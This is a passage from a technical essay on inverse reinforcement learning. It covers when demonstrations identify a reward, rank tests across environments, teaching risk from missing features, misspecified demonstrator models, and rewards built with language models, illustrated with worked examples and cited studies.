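The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on where the learner will act. Two are enough for the first place but not for the second, even though the reward, demonstrator and learner are the same. A claim that a few demonstrations are enough to teach a reward is incomplete unless it specifies the environments in which the learner will use the reward.

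### Which ambiguity matters for which use

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. They group together the rewards that no amount of data from a given source could distinguish. If every reward in a group gives the same result for the intended use, the ambiguity is harmless for that use.

Applied to demonstrations, the test gives different answers for different demonstrators:

- An optimal demonstrator whose policy the learner knows in every state leaves many rewards possible, but they all have the same optimal policies in that environment.

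- Trajectories from an optimal demonstrator leave the rewards in unvisited states almost free. The only limit is that leaving the demonstrated path must not become worthwhile. This is enough for a learner that starts where the demonstrator did, but not for one that starts elsewhere.

- A demonstrator who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones provides more information, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how much it costs. If the learner knows how the error rate depends on the cost, only shaping and one other kind of ambiguity remain, apart from rewards in states nobody can reach.

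The other kind arises in rewards that depend on the next state. Behavior depends only on an action's average score over its possible outcomes, so a learner can raise the score of one outcome and lower that of another without contradicting any demonstration, as long as the average stays the same. An outcome that never occurs can have any score.

This matters as soon as the dynamics change. In the café example, a learned reward that depends on the next state could correctly give 9 points for arriving at the café but also give 100 points for turning left and arriving at the park, because turning left never led there before the swap. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every state and action whose outcome probabilities change, and for any average score you choose, some reward fits the old environment perfectly but gives that state and action the chosen score in the new one. No number of demonstrations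 in the old environment can rule that reward out. They note that the result relies on letting the reward depend on the next state.

### Demonstrations in a second environment

A visitor who turns right after the café moves provides the missing information, since a liking for left turns cannot explain both choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out when a second environment settles the reward. They assume that the demonstrator maximizes reward plus λ times an entropy bonus, and so takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. They also assume that the learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's exact action probabilities π(a|s). The ambiguity then follows in three steps:

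1. For such a demonstrator, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected total after action a and V is the expected total from state s, both including future bonuses.

2. By definition, Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)].

3. Combining the two gives R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The demonstrations reveal π but not V, and any choice of V gives a reward that explains them perfectly. The last two terms are the shaping formula with Φ = −V. With 100 states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy determines 300 of them, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the other 100 stay free.

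In a second environment with the same reward, step 3 gives another expression for each R(s, a), with a different π, different dynamics and a different V. Setting the two expressions equal gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the solution is unique except for a constant added to the reward. The second environment can differ in its dynamics or only in its discount factor, since either difference can separate the immediate reward from the value of what follows.

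*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easy way to check the condition. The learner writes the equations as a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent columns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than twice the number of states. In 100 tests with randomly generated dynamics, 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35.

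Some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many environments the demonstrations come from. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, a reward could include a bonus for sunny days, and no behavior would reveal it, because the agent can't affect the weather.

That bonus is also harmless, so a learner doesn't need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which checks whether every reward that fits the observed environments leads to optimal behavior in a particular new one. They tried it on a grid with 400 states, where wind pushes the agent in random directions. The reward was never fully identifiable, but any reward that fit demonstrations under four different wind distributions also gave an optimal policy under other wind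 distributions.

The number of environments needed to identify a reward can grow slowly with the size of the task. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a powerful learner that can watch the demonstrator in any environment it chooses. For a reward defined on d states, this learner needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments to identify the reward to within ε, apart from differences they consider superficial.

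### When the demonstrator's policy is known only from samples

The rank tests assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact policy, which would take unlimited demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that passing a rank test can mean very little when the number of demonstrations is finite.

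Their example has two states and two actions, and the true reward is 1 point in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, the actions have no effect. In the second, one of the actions in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by β. The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero. But when β is small, the exact opposite of the true reward explains both demonstrators' behavior almost perfectly. A learner that adopts it will do badly in a new environment where actions matter.

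With β = 0.01 and λ = 1, the demonstrator chooses the better action in state 0 about 50.2% of the time. Under the opposite reward, it would choose that action about 49.8% of the time. The learner has to see about 200,000 choices in that state before the demonstrator's lead over 50% is twice the typical chance variation. The second environment therefore makes the reward identifiable in principle, but identifying it takes so many demonstrations that teaching the reward no longer takes fewer than teaching the policy.

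Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail test with an angle θ that measures how much the two environments differ in what they leave ambiguous about the reward. If each demonstrator is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the learner's loss in any new environment is at most a constant times ε̂ / sin²(θ/2). Halving a small angle makes this bound about four times larger, so keeping the same bound requires an ε̂ about four times smaller. The number of demonstrations in their guarantee grows as 1/ε̂², so it rises about 16-fold. The constants can be enormous, and they describe the worst case.

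The proven guarantee for a reward learned in just one environment is weaker and covers only environments with similar dynamics. Part of the loss it permits comes from the difference between the environments, and more demonstrations do not reduce that part.

An experiment tested the theory on a windy grid, with one demonstrator in a north wind and one in an east wind, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. When stronger winds made the two environments differ more, the learned reward transferred better to a south wind and to a grid where the actions had swapped meanings.

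If the choice of environments matters this much, the learner can gain by choosing them. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for situations where changing the environment is cheap and demonstrations are expensive. A robotics lab, for instance, can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their method has two phases:

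1. The learner requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward.

2. From then on, it requests the next demonstrations in the environment whose best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that it knows least about.

After the first phase, the upper bound on loss in the available environments shrinks as 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds. Having more environments to choose from can lengthen the first phase but does not slow this rate. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The method assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the learner knows how random the demonstrator's choices are.

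### Rewards that fit only the demonstrated states

The theorems describe which rewards are possible, but a practical method has to pick one. Maximum-entropy IRL, a popular family of methods, seeks a reward that explains the demonstrations while assuming as little else as possible. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that such methods can produce rewards that are high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere.

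Their own method evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. An inner step improves the policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward. An outer step then measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrated ones and adjusts the reward to bring the next policy's closer. Behavioral cloning uses the same measure to adjust the policy directly. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward also has to guide it in states the demonstrations don't cover.

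In the first test, a point had to move to the center of a square in five steps, and the four demonstrations started from the corners. BC-IRL learned a reward that rose smoothly toward the center from every direction, while adversarial IRL, a maximum-entropy method that trains a classifier, learned a reward shaped like an X along the four demonstrated paths. Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting points between the arms of the X. Their final squared distance from the goal averaged 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with the adversarial one, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

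The X-shaped reward is a poor guide, but it peaks close to the goal. When Szot and colleagues tripled the training from 5 to 15 million steps, the adversarial reward brought the point to within 0.08 of the goal. Much of what they call overfitting therefore made planning harder without making the goal wrong. With an exact planner, the two rewards might have performed almost equally well. On a version of the task with an obstacle, BC-IRL's advantage over the best maximum-entropy method was also small (0.79 against 0.83).

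The second test used a simulated robot arm and 100 demonstrations of reaching for goals within a cube 0.2 meters wide. The learned rewards then had to train new policies for goals in larger cubes:

| Width of the goal region | BC-IRL's reward | Adversarial IRL's reward | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 35% |

The largest cube has about 21 times the volume of the original, so nearly all its goals were new. There, the policy trained on the adversarial reward did no better than the cloned policy, even though it had a million steps of practice with the new goals and the cloned policy had none.

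As at the forks, where the demonstrations came from mattered, but adding more from the small cube hardly helped. BC-IRL's success rate in the largest cube was 69% with 5 demonstrations and 76% with 100, a difference well within the variation between runs. Adversarial IRL's was 42% with 5 and 38% with 100.

### Assumptions in place of demonstrations

A learner can also reduce ambiguity by considering fewer rewards. If rewards may depend only on the state, the visitor's left turn must mean that the café is better than the park, and the learner will go right after the café and the park swap places. Cao and colleagues show that the learner can then identify the reward up to a constant from a single environment, if actions differ enough in where they lead. This restriction requires no extra demonstrations, but it excludes the rewards of people who care about the action itself, such as a driver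 who dislikes left turns.

Restricting the reward to a short list of features can have the same effect. Rolland and colleagues tried this on a 400-state model of a firm that decides each year how much to invest and cannot influence its productivity level. Two environments gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify an unrestricted reward. With the reward restricted to three features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the same two environments identified it exactly. But if the list omits something the demonstrator cares about, the learner can become certain of a wrong reward.

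A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. Cao and colleagues consider tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the reward does not change over time and the learner knows the value of each final state. At the last step the demonstrator has no later rewards to consider, so the learner can infer from its choices how the actions in a state compare in immediate reward. The learner can then use earlier choices to infer how the states compare. If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent can stay put in its starting state, a deadline one step longer than the time needed to reach the farthest state is enough. The learner must know the demonstrator's action probabilities for every amount of time remaining, which may take many demonstrations.

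### A learner that knows it is being taught

Brown and Niekum's learner, which treats its demonstrations as teaching, can also narrow down the rewards. Their example is a chain of states with three features, orange, white and black. After one demonstration, several policies are still possible, and an ordinary Bayesian learner considers the rewards behind them equally likely. The teaching-aware learner concludes that orange and black are equally good and that both are better than white. It rules out a constant preference for black, for example, because a teacher with that preference would have shown a more informative trajectory, from the left end all the way to the right.

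For each candidate reward, this learner works out which demonstrations would have taught it best. It then compares how informative those demonstrations and the actual ones would be if that reward were the true one. The larger the gap, the less probability the learner gives the reward. A number set in advance controls how strongly the gap counts, and at zero the method is ordinary Bayesian IRL. The method takes a lot of computation because the learner has to solve a teaching problem for every reward it considers.

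At the forks, one demonstration could be enough for such a learner. If it sees only the detour at fork 30, it can reason that a teacher who would take the detour up to fork 80 would have shown fork 80. It correctly concludes that the traveler switches to the mud at fork 31.

If the recording was chosen at random and the traveler takes the detour up to fork 80, the same reasoning makes the learner wrong at 50 forks. An ordinary learner that assumed a penalty in the middle of the remaining range would be wrong at about 15. This risk is considerable with human teachers, who often choose demonstrations poorly.

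Knowing how the teacher chooses examples also doesn't help a learner who moves to a place with more forks. If forks 31 to 49 don't exist where the teaching happens, a good teacher shows forks 30 and 50 whether the penalty is 31 or 49, so the learner can't infer anything about the 19 missing forks from the choice of examples.

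## When the features or the model of the demonstrator are wrong

The argument's fifth premise is that the learner's reward class contains the true reward and that the demonstrator chooses actions the way the learner assumes. If this premise is false, the class may contain no reward that works, and more demonstrations would not change that.

### Two kinds of mud

Suppose the traveler now meets 200 forks. At 100 of them the short branch crosses deep mud, with a penalty of 60.5, and at the other 100 it crosses shallow mud, with a penalty of 10.5. Each group has one detour of every length from 1 to 100 steps. The traveler takes detours of up to 60 steps around deep mud and up to 10 steps around shallow mud. The reward learner is given the length of every detour, but it has only one feature for mud, so it fits a single penalty m.

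Whatever m the learner settles on, it takes detours up to some length k around both kinds. It then chooses wrongly at |60 − k| deep forks and |10 − k| shallow ones. These add up to 50 for any k from 10 to 60, and to more for any other k. The learner therefore gets at least 25% of the forks wrong, however many demonstrations it has seen.

A learner that stores one action per fork and tosses a coin elsewhere does better than the reward learner once it has seen more than 100 different forks, which takes about 139 random demonstrations:

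| Random demonstrations | Forks the table learner gets wrong | Forks the reward learner gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | At least 50 |
| 139 | 50 | At least 50 |
| 500 | 8 | At least 50 |
| 1,000 | Fewer than 1 | At least 50 |

The demonstrations may not reveal the problem. If a teacher shows the 60-step detour around deep mud and the crossing where the detour would take 61 steps, any m between 60 and 61 fits both. The learner then takes the detour at 50 shallow forks where the traveler would walk through the mud. Demonstrations at the other 98 deep forks would fit these values of m too.

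A set of demonstrations that includes both deep and shallow mud can reveal that something is wrong. The 60-step detour around deep mud implies that m is at least 60, while a crossing of shallow mud where the detour would take 11 steps implies that m is at most 11. If the demonstrations are drawn at random from all 200 forks, a set of ten contains a contradiction about 75% of the time, and a set of 20 about 97% of the time. But the learner can't tell from the contradiction alone what is wrong, because the traveler may have made a mistake, or the learner may have the wrong length for one of the detours.

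With a separate feature for each kind of mud, four demonstrations settle all 200 forks, one on either side of each threshold.

### A teacher and a learner with different features

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies this mismatch for linear rewards in general. The true reward is R(s) = w\*·φ(s), where the weight vector w\* has length 1. The learner sees Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where the matrix A can leave features out or add several together, as the single mud feature does. As in Abbeel and Ng's loop, the learner finds a policy that matches the teacher's feature totals, but only for the features it sees.

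Some differences between policies are invisible to such a learner. In terms of feature totals, these are the vectors v with Av = 0. The teaching risk is the largest change in true reward that an invisible difference of length 1 can make:

ρ = max { w\*·v : Av = 0, ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }

ρ lies between 0 and 1 and equals the length of the part of w\* that A hides. If the learner simply lacks some features, ρ is the square root of the sum of the missing features' squared weights.

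At the 200 forks, the features are deep crossings, shallow crossings and extra steps. Their weights are −60.5, −10.5 and −1, or about −0.985, −0.171 and −0.016 when scaled to length 1. The learner sees only the total number of crossings, so it can't detect a swap of a deep crossing for a shallow one. That gives a teaching risk of ρ = (0.985 − 0.171)/√2 ≈ 0.58. Combining two features can be worse than ignoring one of them. A learner with a feature for deep mud and none for shallow mud would have a teaching risk of only 0.17. It would also choose better, since after the two deep demonstrations it would be wrong only at the ten shallow forks where the traveler takes the detour.

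Suppose the learner's policy matches the teacher's visible feature totals to within ε. Haug and colleagues prove that its true value then differs from the teacher's by less than

ε/σ + ρD

Here D is the largest distance between the full feature totals of any two policies, and σ is the shortest length to which A can shrink a unit vector that is at right angles to everything it hides. The proof has two steps:

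1. Split the difference between the two policies' full feature totals into a hidden part and a part at right angles to it. The second part has length less than ε/σ, and because w\* has length 1, it changes the value by less than ε/σ.

2. The hidden part has length at most D, and each unit of it changes the value by at most ρ.

More demonstrations can reduce ε and with it the first term, but they have no effect on the second.

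An example with five cells in a row shows how large the second term can be. From left to right, the rewards are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and moves left or right at every step. The learner sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell. That cell has a weight of zero, so ρ is 1. The optimal policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, for a long-run average of 0.75 per step. The mirror-image policy goes left and averages −0.75, but it visits the middle cell equally often, so the learner may adopt either policy.

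Haug and colleagues point out that a worse demonstration is safer here. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner may still adopt the mirror image, but that averages only −0.25.

They also prove that when ρ is above zero, the teacher's optimal policy is not optimal under any nonzero reward the learner can express. In principle, a learner that knew the whole policy could notice the mismatch. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. In a task with finitely many states, the set has corners, so a small mismatch can be both undetectable and harmless. If the penalties were 60.5 for deep mud and 60.2 for shallow mud, ρ would be about 0.002, and a single penalty of 60.3 would give the right action at all 200 forks.

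### Teaching features as well as demonstrations

Demonstrations can't lower the teaching risk ρ, so Haug and colleagues let the teacher add features too. This could mean pointing out something for a human learner to watch for, or installing another sensor in a car. They restrict the teacher to a fixed list of features, because otherwise it could add the true reward itself and reduce ρ to zero. In each round, the teacher adds the feature that lowers ρ the most, and the learner trains a new policy to match the demonstrations.

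They tested this on grids like Abbeel and Ng's. The first was 20 by 20 cells, divided into 100 blocks with one feature each. Each learner was given between 1 and 100 random combinations of these features, with five learners for each number. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, so the bound is very conservative. High risk reduced performance least when the discount factor was close to 1, because a learner then loses little by walking to a distant reward it can detect, even if it can't detect the nearest one.

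On a smaller grid with 25 blocks, a few blocks had high rewards or were obstacles with large penalties, and the rest had rewards near zero. The learner began with five random combinations of features. In most of 100 runs, the first feature the method taught was for one of two high-reward blocks or one of two obstacles.

Haug and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing features from a list of 70 on the larger grid, again over 100 runs. Choosing by teaching risk worked much better than choosing at random. Choosing the feature that would most improve the learner's performance worked slightly better still, but it requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm and simulate it with every remaining feature.

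How much a few features reduce the teaching risk depends on how the weights are spread. If 100 blocks all have weights of the same size, a learner that sees 75 of them still has a teaching risk of 0.5. If four blocks carry nearly all the weight, seeing just those four brings the risk close to zero.

Guarantees of fast teaching usually assume that this problem doesn't arise. In Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues' *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the teacher watches the learner's policy and picks each demonstration to bring the learner's reward weights as close as possible to a target. If the available demonstrations are varied enough, the number the learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. But to guarantee that the learner performs within ε of the teacher, Kamalaruban and colleagues assume that some reward in the learner's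 class gives a policy that performs within ε/2 of the teacher. At the 200 forks, no single mud penalty satisfies that assumption when ε is small.

### When the demonstrator chooses differently

A learner also needs a rule that connects the reward to the demonstrator's choices, and this rule can be wrong even if the reward class is right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in this rule are harmless, meaning that the inferred reward always has the same optimal policies as the true one. They assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy, so their results describe the errors that remain even after unlimited demonstrations.

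| Rule the learner assumes | Harmless errors |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator takes only optimal actions | None |
| An action's probability rises exponentially with its value (Boltzmann rationality) | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| The demonstrator maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus | A wrong weight on the bonus, and others that are hard to describe simply |

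In the second row, the learner can be wrong about how often the demonstrator makes mistakes and which mistakes are more common, and still infer a reward with the right optimal policies. If the reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about how steeply the probability of the demonstrator choosing an action rises with that action's value.

None of the three rules is robust to a wrong discount factor (γ). Suppose a traveler with γ = 0.9 chooses a prize of 5 one step away over a prize of 10 eight steps away, since 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 is more than 0.9⁸ × 10 ≈ 4.3. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 concludes that the near prize is worth at least 93% (0.99⁷) as much as the far one, when it is actually worth half as much. Assuming the wrong dynamics can cause similar errors. Skalse and Abate found the discount-factor result surprising, because researchers often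 choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely check it against the demonstrator's.

Skalse and Abate expected an almost correct discount factor γ to give an almost correct reward, but later proved that it need not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between two rewards from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. If the learner allows every possible reward, even a tiny error in γ or in the dynamics can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one. If the model of the demonstrator allows for mistakes, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to almost the opposite reward. A policy estimated from finitely many demonstrations always contains small errors.

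These are worst cases. Opposite rewards can give nearly the same behavior when the choice of action barely matters, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example, but a wrong choice then loses almost nothing in that environment. The result for the discount factor uses potential-based shaping. The learner may infer a reward with very large shaping terms, which cancel only under the discount factor it assumes and can outweigh the rest of the reward under a slightly different one.

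Skalse and Abate note that a smaller reward class may exclude the rewards that cause this problem, as long as it still contains the true one. A small class can therefore protect a learner from errors in γ, but it is also more likely to be missing a feature.

### Options the demonstrator did not have

The learner can also be wrong about what else the demonstrator could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging distracts them from a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

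Something similar can happen at the original hundred forks, where m is 30.5. Suppose the traveler misses the sign for the detour at fork 5 and crosses the mud. A learner that stores one action per fork gets that fork wrong. A reward learner that assumes the traveler saw the sign concludes that m is at most 5, and gets at least 25 forks wrong. It applies what it infers about m to every fork, so a mistaken demonstration can affect as many forks as a good one.

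Freedman and colleagues measured the damage on four grids of 20 by 20 cells, some of which contained lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and a robot inferred the weights for lava and for each step while assuming a different set. The table gives the average score lost compared with a robot that saw the same route but assumed the right set:

| Did the person have the best route? | Routes the robot assumed | Average loss |
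|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some added | 2.059 |

A negative loss means that the wrong assumption happened to help. The median loss was zero in every row, so most of these errors made no difference. The average in the last row is high because of a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. In one example, the person had two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route in the robot's set was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long routes.

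Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err toward assuming too many options. The second row supports this, but only for people whose options included the best route. In a fifth grid, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed one more option, a route that avoided the lava altogether, and this led to a loss of 0.666 points.

### Noticing that no reward fits

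A learner that keeps track of how well its best reward explains the demonstrations can sometimes detect these faults. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that does this. The robot gives each trajectory x a probability proportional to exp(−β θ·Φ(x)), where Φ(x) holds the trajectory's feature totals, θ holds their weights, and θ·Φ(x) is the cost, or negative reward. The number β describes how consistently the person keeps the cost low. Many methods fix β in advance, but this robot infers it together with θ. If β comes out low for every θ, no reward in the class explains the person's behavior well.

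Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| What the people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for all weights |
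| The same, from a different starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop, from some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 |

In the third row, some of the routes that avoided the person happened to avoid the laptop too. Those demonstrations fit a wrong reward very well, as do demonstrations that come only from deep mud. When the robot used all 12 demonstrations together, β fell, because other people had gone straight past the laptop.

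The fourth row shows the opposite mistake. The trajectory the robot rates best drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the arm gradually. So even though the robot had the right feature, a single natural movement looked almost like one it couldn't explain.

At the 200 forks, the best single mud penalty fails to predict a quarter of the traveler's choices. A learner that allows for mistakes could attribute those choices to carelessness, so it needs more demonstrations to tell a careless demonstrator from a missing feature.

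A robot that finds no good explanation for a person's input can stop and ask, or it can give that input less weight. Bobu and colleagues tested the second option with another 12 people, who pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its behavior ended up significantly closer to what the people were asked to teach if it gave less weight to pushes it couldn't explain. When it had the feature, doing this made no significant difference.

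Bobu and colleagues warn that misfit becomes harder to detect as the reward class grows, because for almost any single demonstration, a large class contains a reward that explains it.

### What extra features cost

A designer can reduce the risk of a missing feature by including more of them. At the 200 forks, suppose the learner divides the mud into finer and finer varieties, each with a penalty of its own. Up to two demonstrations are then necessary for each variety, one on either side of its threshold:

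| Varieties of mud | Forks of each variety | Demonstrations a teacher needs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2, with at least 50 forks still wrong |
| 2 | 100 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

With 20 varieties, the learner can handle many differences its designer didn't anticipate, and it still needs only a fifth as many demonstrations as a table. With 200, it no longer needs fewer demonstrations than a table, and no pattern of choices can contradict it, so the demonstrations can't reveal that its assumptions are wrong.

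The best number of features therefore depends on how well the designer knows the task. Two features are ideal for someone who knows that only the depth of the mud matters. Someone who suspects that color or smell matters too has to include those features and collect more demonstrations, even if the extra features turn out to be irrelevant.

The designer doesn't have to choose features if a neural network computes the reward from raw measurements. But Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) write in *Masked IRL* that such networks need many demonstrations, because with only a few they learn accidental patterns in irrelevant measurements.

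Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, compared a restricted reward (a short program) with a flexible one (a transformer network) on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, using the same five demonstrations for each. Both took the tracked positions of points on the gripper and the objects as input, and both were trained toward the same goal, mainly that the score should rise steadily during a successful attempt.

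On new successful attempts, the network's score followed progress slightly better than the program's, with a rank correlation of 0.99 against 0.97. The researchers then mixed in partly successful and random attempts and compared each reward's ranking with the simulator's. The network's correlation was 0.60, and the program's was 0.80. All five demonstrations were successes, so a score that rises with time would fit them almost perfectly but would be little help in recognizing failure. When the objects started in unfamiliar positions, the correlations were closer, at 0.52 for the network and 0.57 for the program.

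### Features from language models and people

The program in that comparison came from a language model, which supplied knowledge that five demonstrations could not. The method works as follows:

1. A tracking system turns each video into the movements of points on the gripper, the object and the target.

2. A language model divides the task into stages and labels the stages in the recordings.

3. It then proposes short programs that measure progress, and a numerical search tunes the thresholds and weights in each one on three of the demonstrations.

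4. The language model sees how the best programs scored, including on the other two demonstrations, and revises them.

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations and replaced the language model's stage labels with a person's. These are the correlations with the simulator's ranking:

| Input to the reward learner | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 demonstrations | 0.80 | 0.42 |
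| 5 demonstrations | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10 demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 5 demonstrations with human stage labels | 0.84 | 0.68 |

In unfamiliar positions, the person's labels helped far more than five extra demonstrations. This matches Haug and colleagues' advice to teach features when demonstrations can't supply what is missing.

On a physical arm, a policy trained with the learned reward opened a box in 20 of 20 attempts after 20 minutes of practice. A policy trained with a rival reward model, which had also trained on a large collection of robot recordings, succeeded 8 times. When the same learned reward guided training with the box moved, a different camera angle or a new box, the arm succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts after half an hour. But the robot did not learn the task from the five demonstrations alone. A separate signal indicated whether it had succeeded, and the learned program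 only made practice faster, through potential-based shaping. The policy also started from 5 demonstrations of its own, or 20 for the hardest task.

Hwang and colleagues use a language model to choose which measurements a reward should depend on. In their task, a robot arm hands over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks the relevant numbers. The reward is a neural network that takes all 19 as input, but training penalizes it whenever randomly changing an unmarked number affects its output. A comparable learner that received the instruction without the marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to judge pairs of trajectories equally well. Five demonstrations per preference were enough for strong results, though the network had been trained on many preferences at once.

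A demonstration can help to clarify a vague instruction. If someone says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstrated route with the shortest one and suggests what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right reading 76.4% of the time. When the model marked the relevant numbers from the vague instructions, it missed 9% of them, and nearly half of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. After clarification, only about 30% of the marked numbers were irrelevant, but the model missed 12% of the relevant ones.

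In *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes the whole reward as code and improves it over many rounds, using expert demonstrations and examples of failure. It accurately recovered the task's reward in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. Some of the recovered rewards gave a reinforcement learner too little guidance to learn the task, so the language model added intermediate rewards in a further phase.

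The 4.7-fold saving is relative to another reward learner, and Xu and colleagues also compared their method with other reward models. Neither result measures how many demonstrations a cloner would need, or how well it would perform with the same help from a language model.

A language model can also introduce misspecification by leaving out something that matters. Hwang and colleagues tested a stricter version of their method that sets every unmarked number to zero. With perfect marks, it beat the learner that had no marks. With GPT-4o's marks it did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, probably because more data could not restore a number that the method had deleted. The penalty version still beat the learner without marks when given the same imperfect marks, since a network can use an unmarked number if doing so improves its fit to the demonstrations enough to outweigh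 the penalty. On a physical arm, with 1,200 human demonstrations of 50 preferences, the penalty version's trajectories lost 45% less reward than those of the learner without marks, and 59% less when the marks were perfect.
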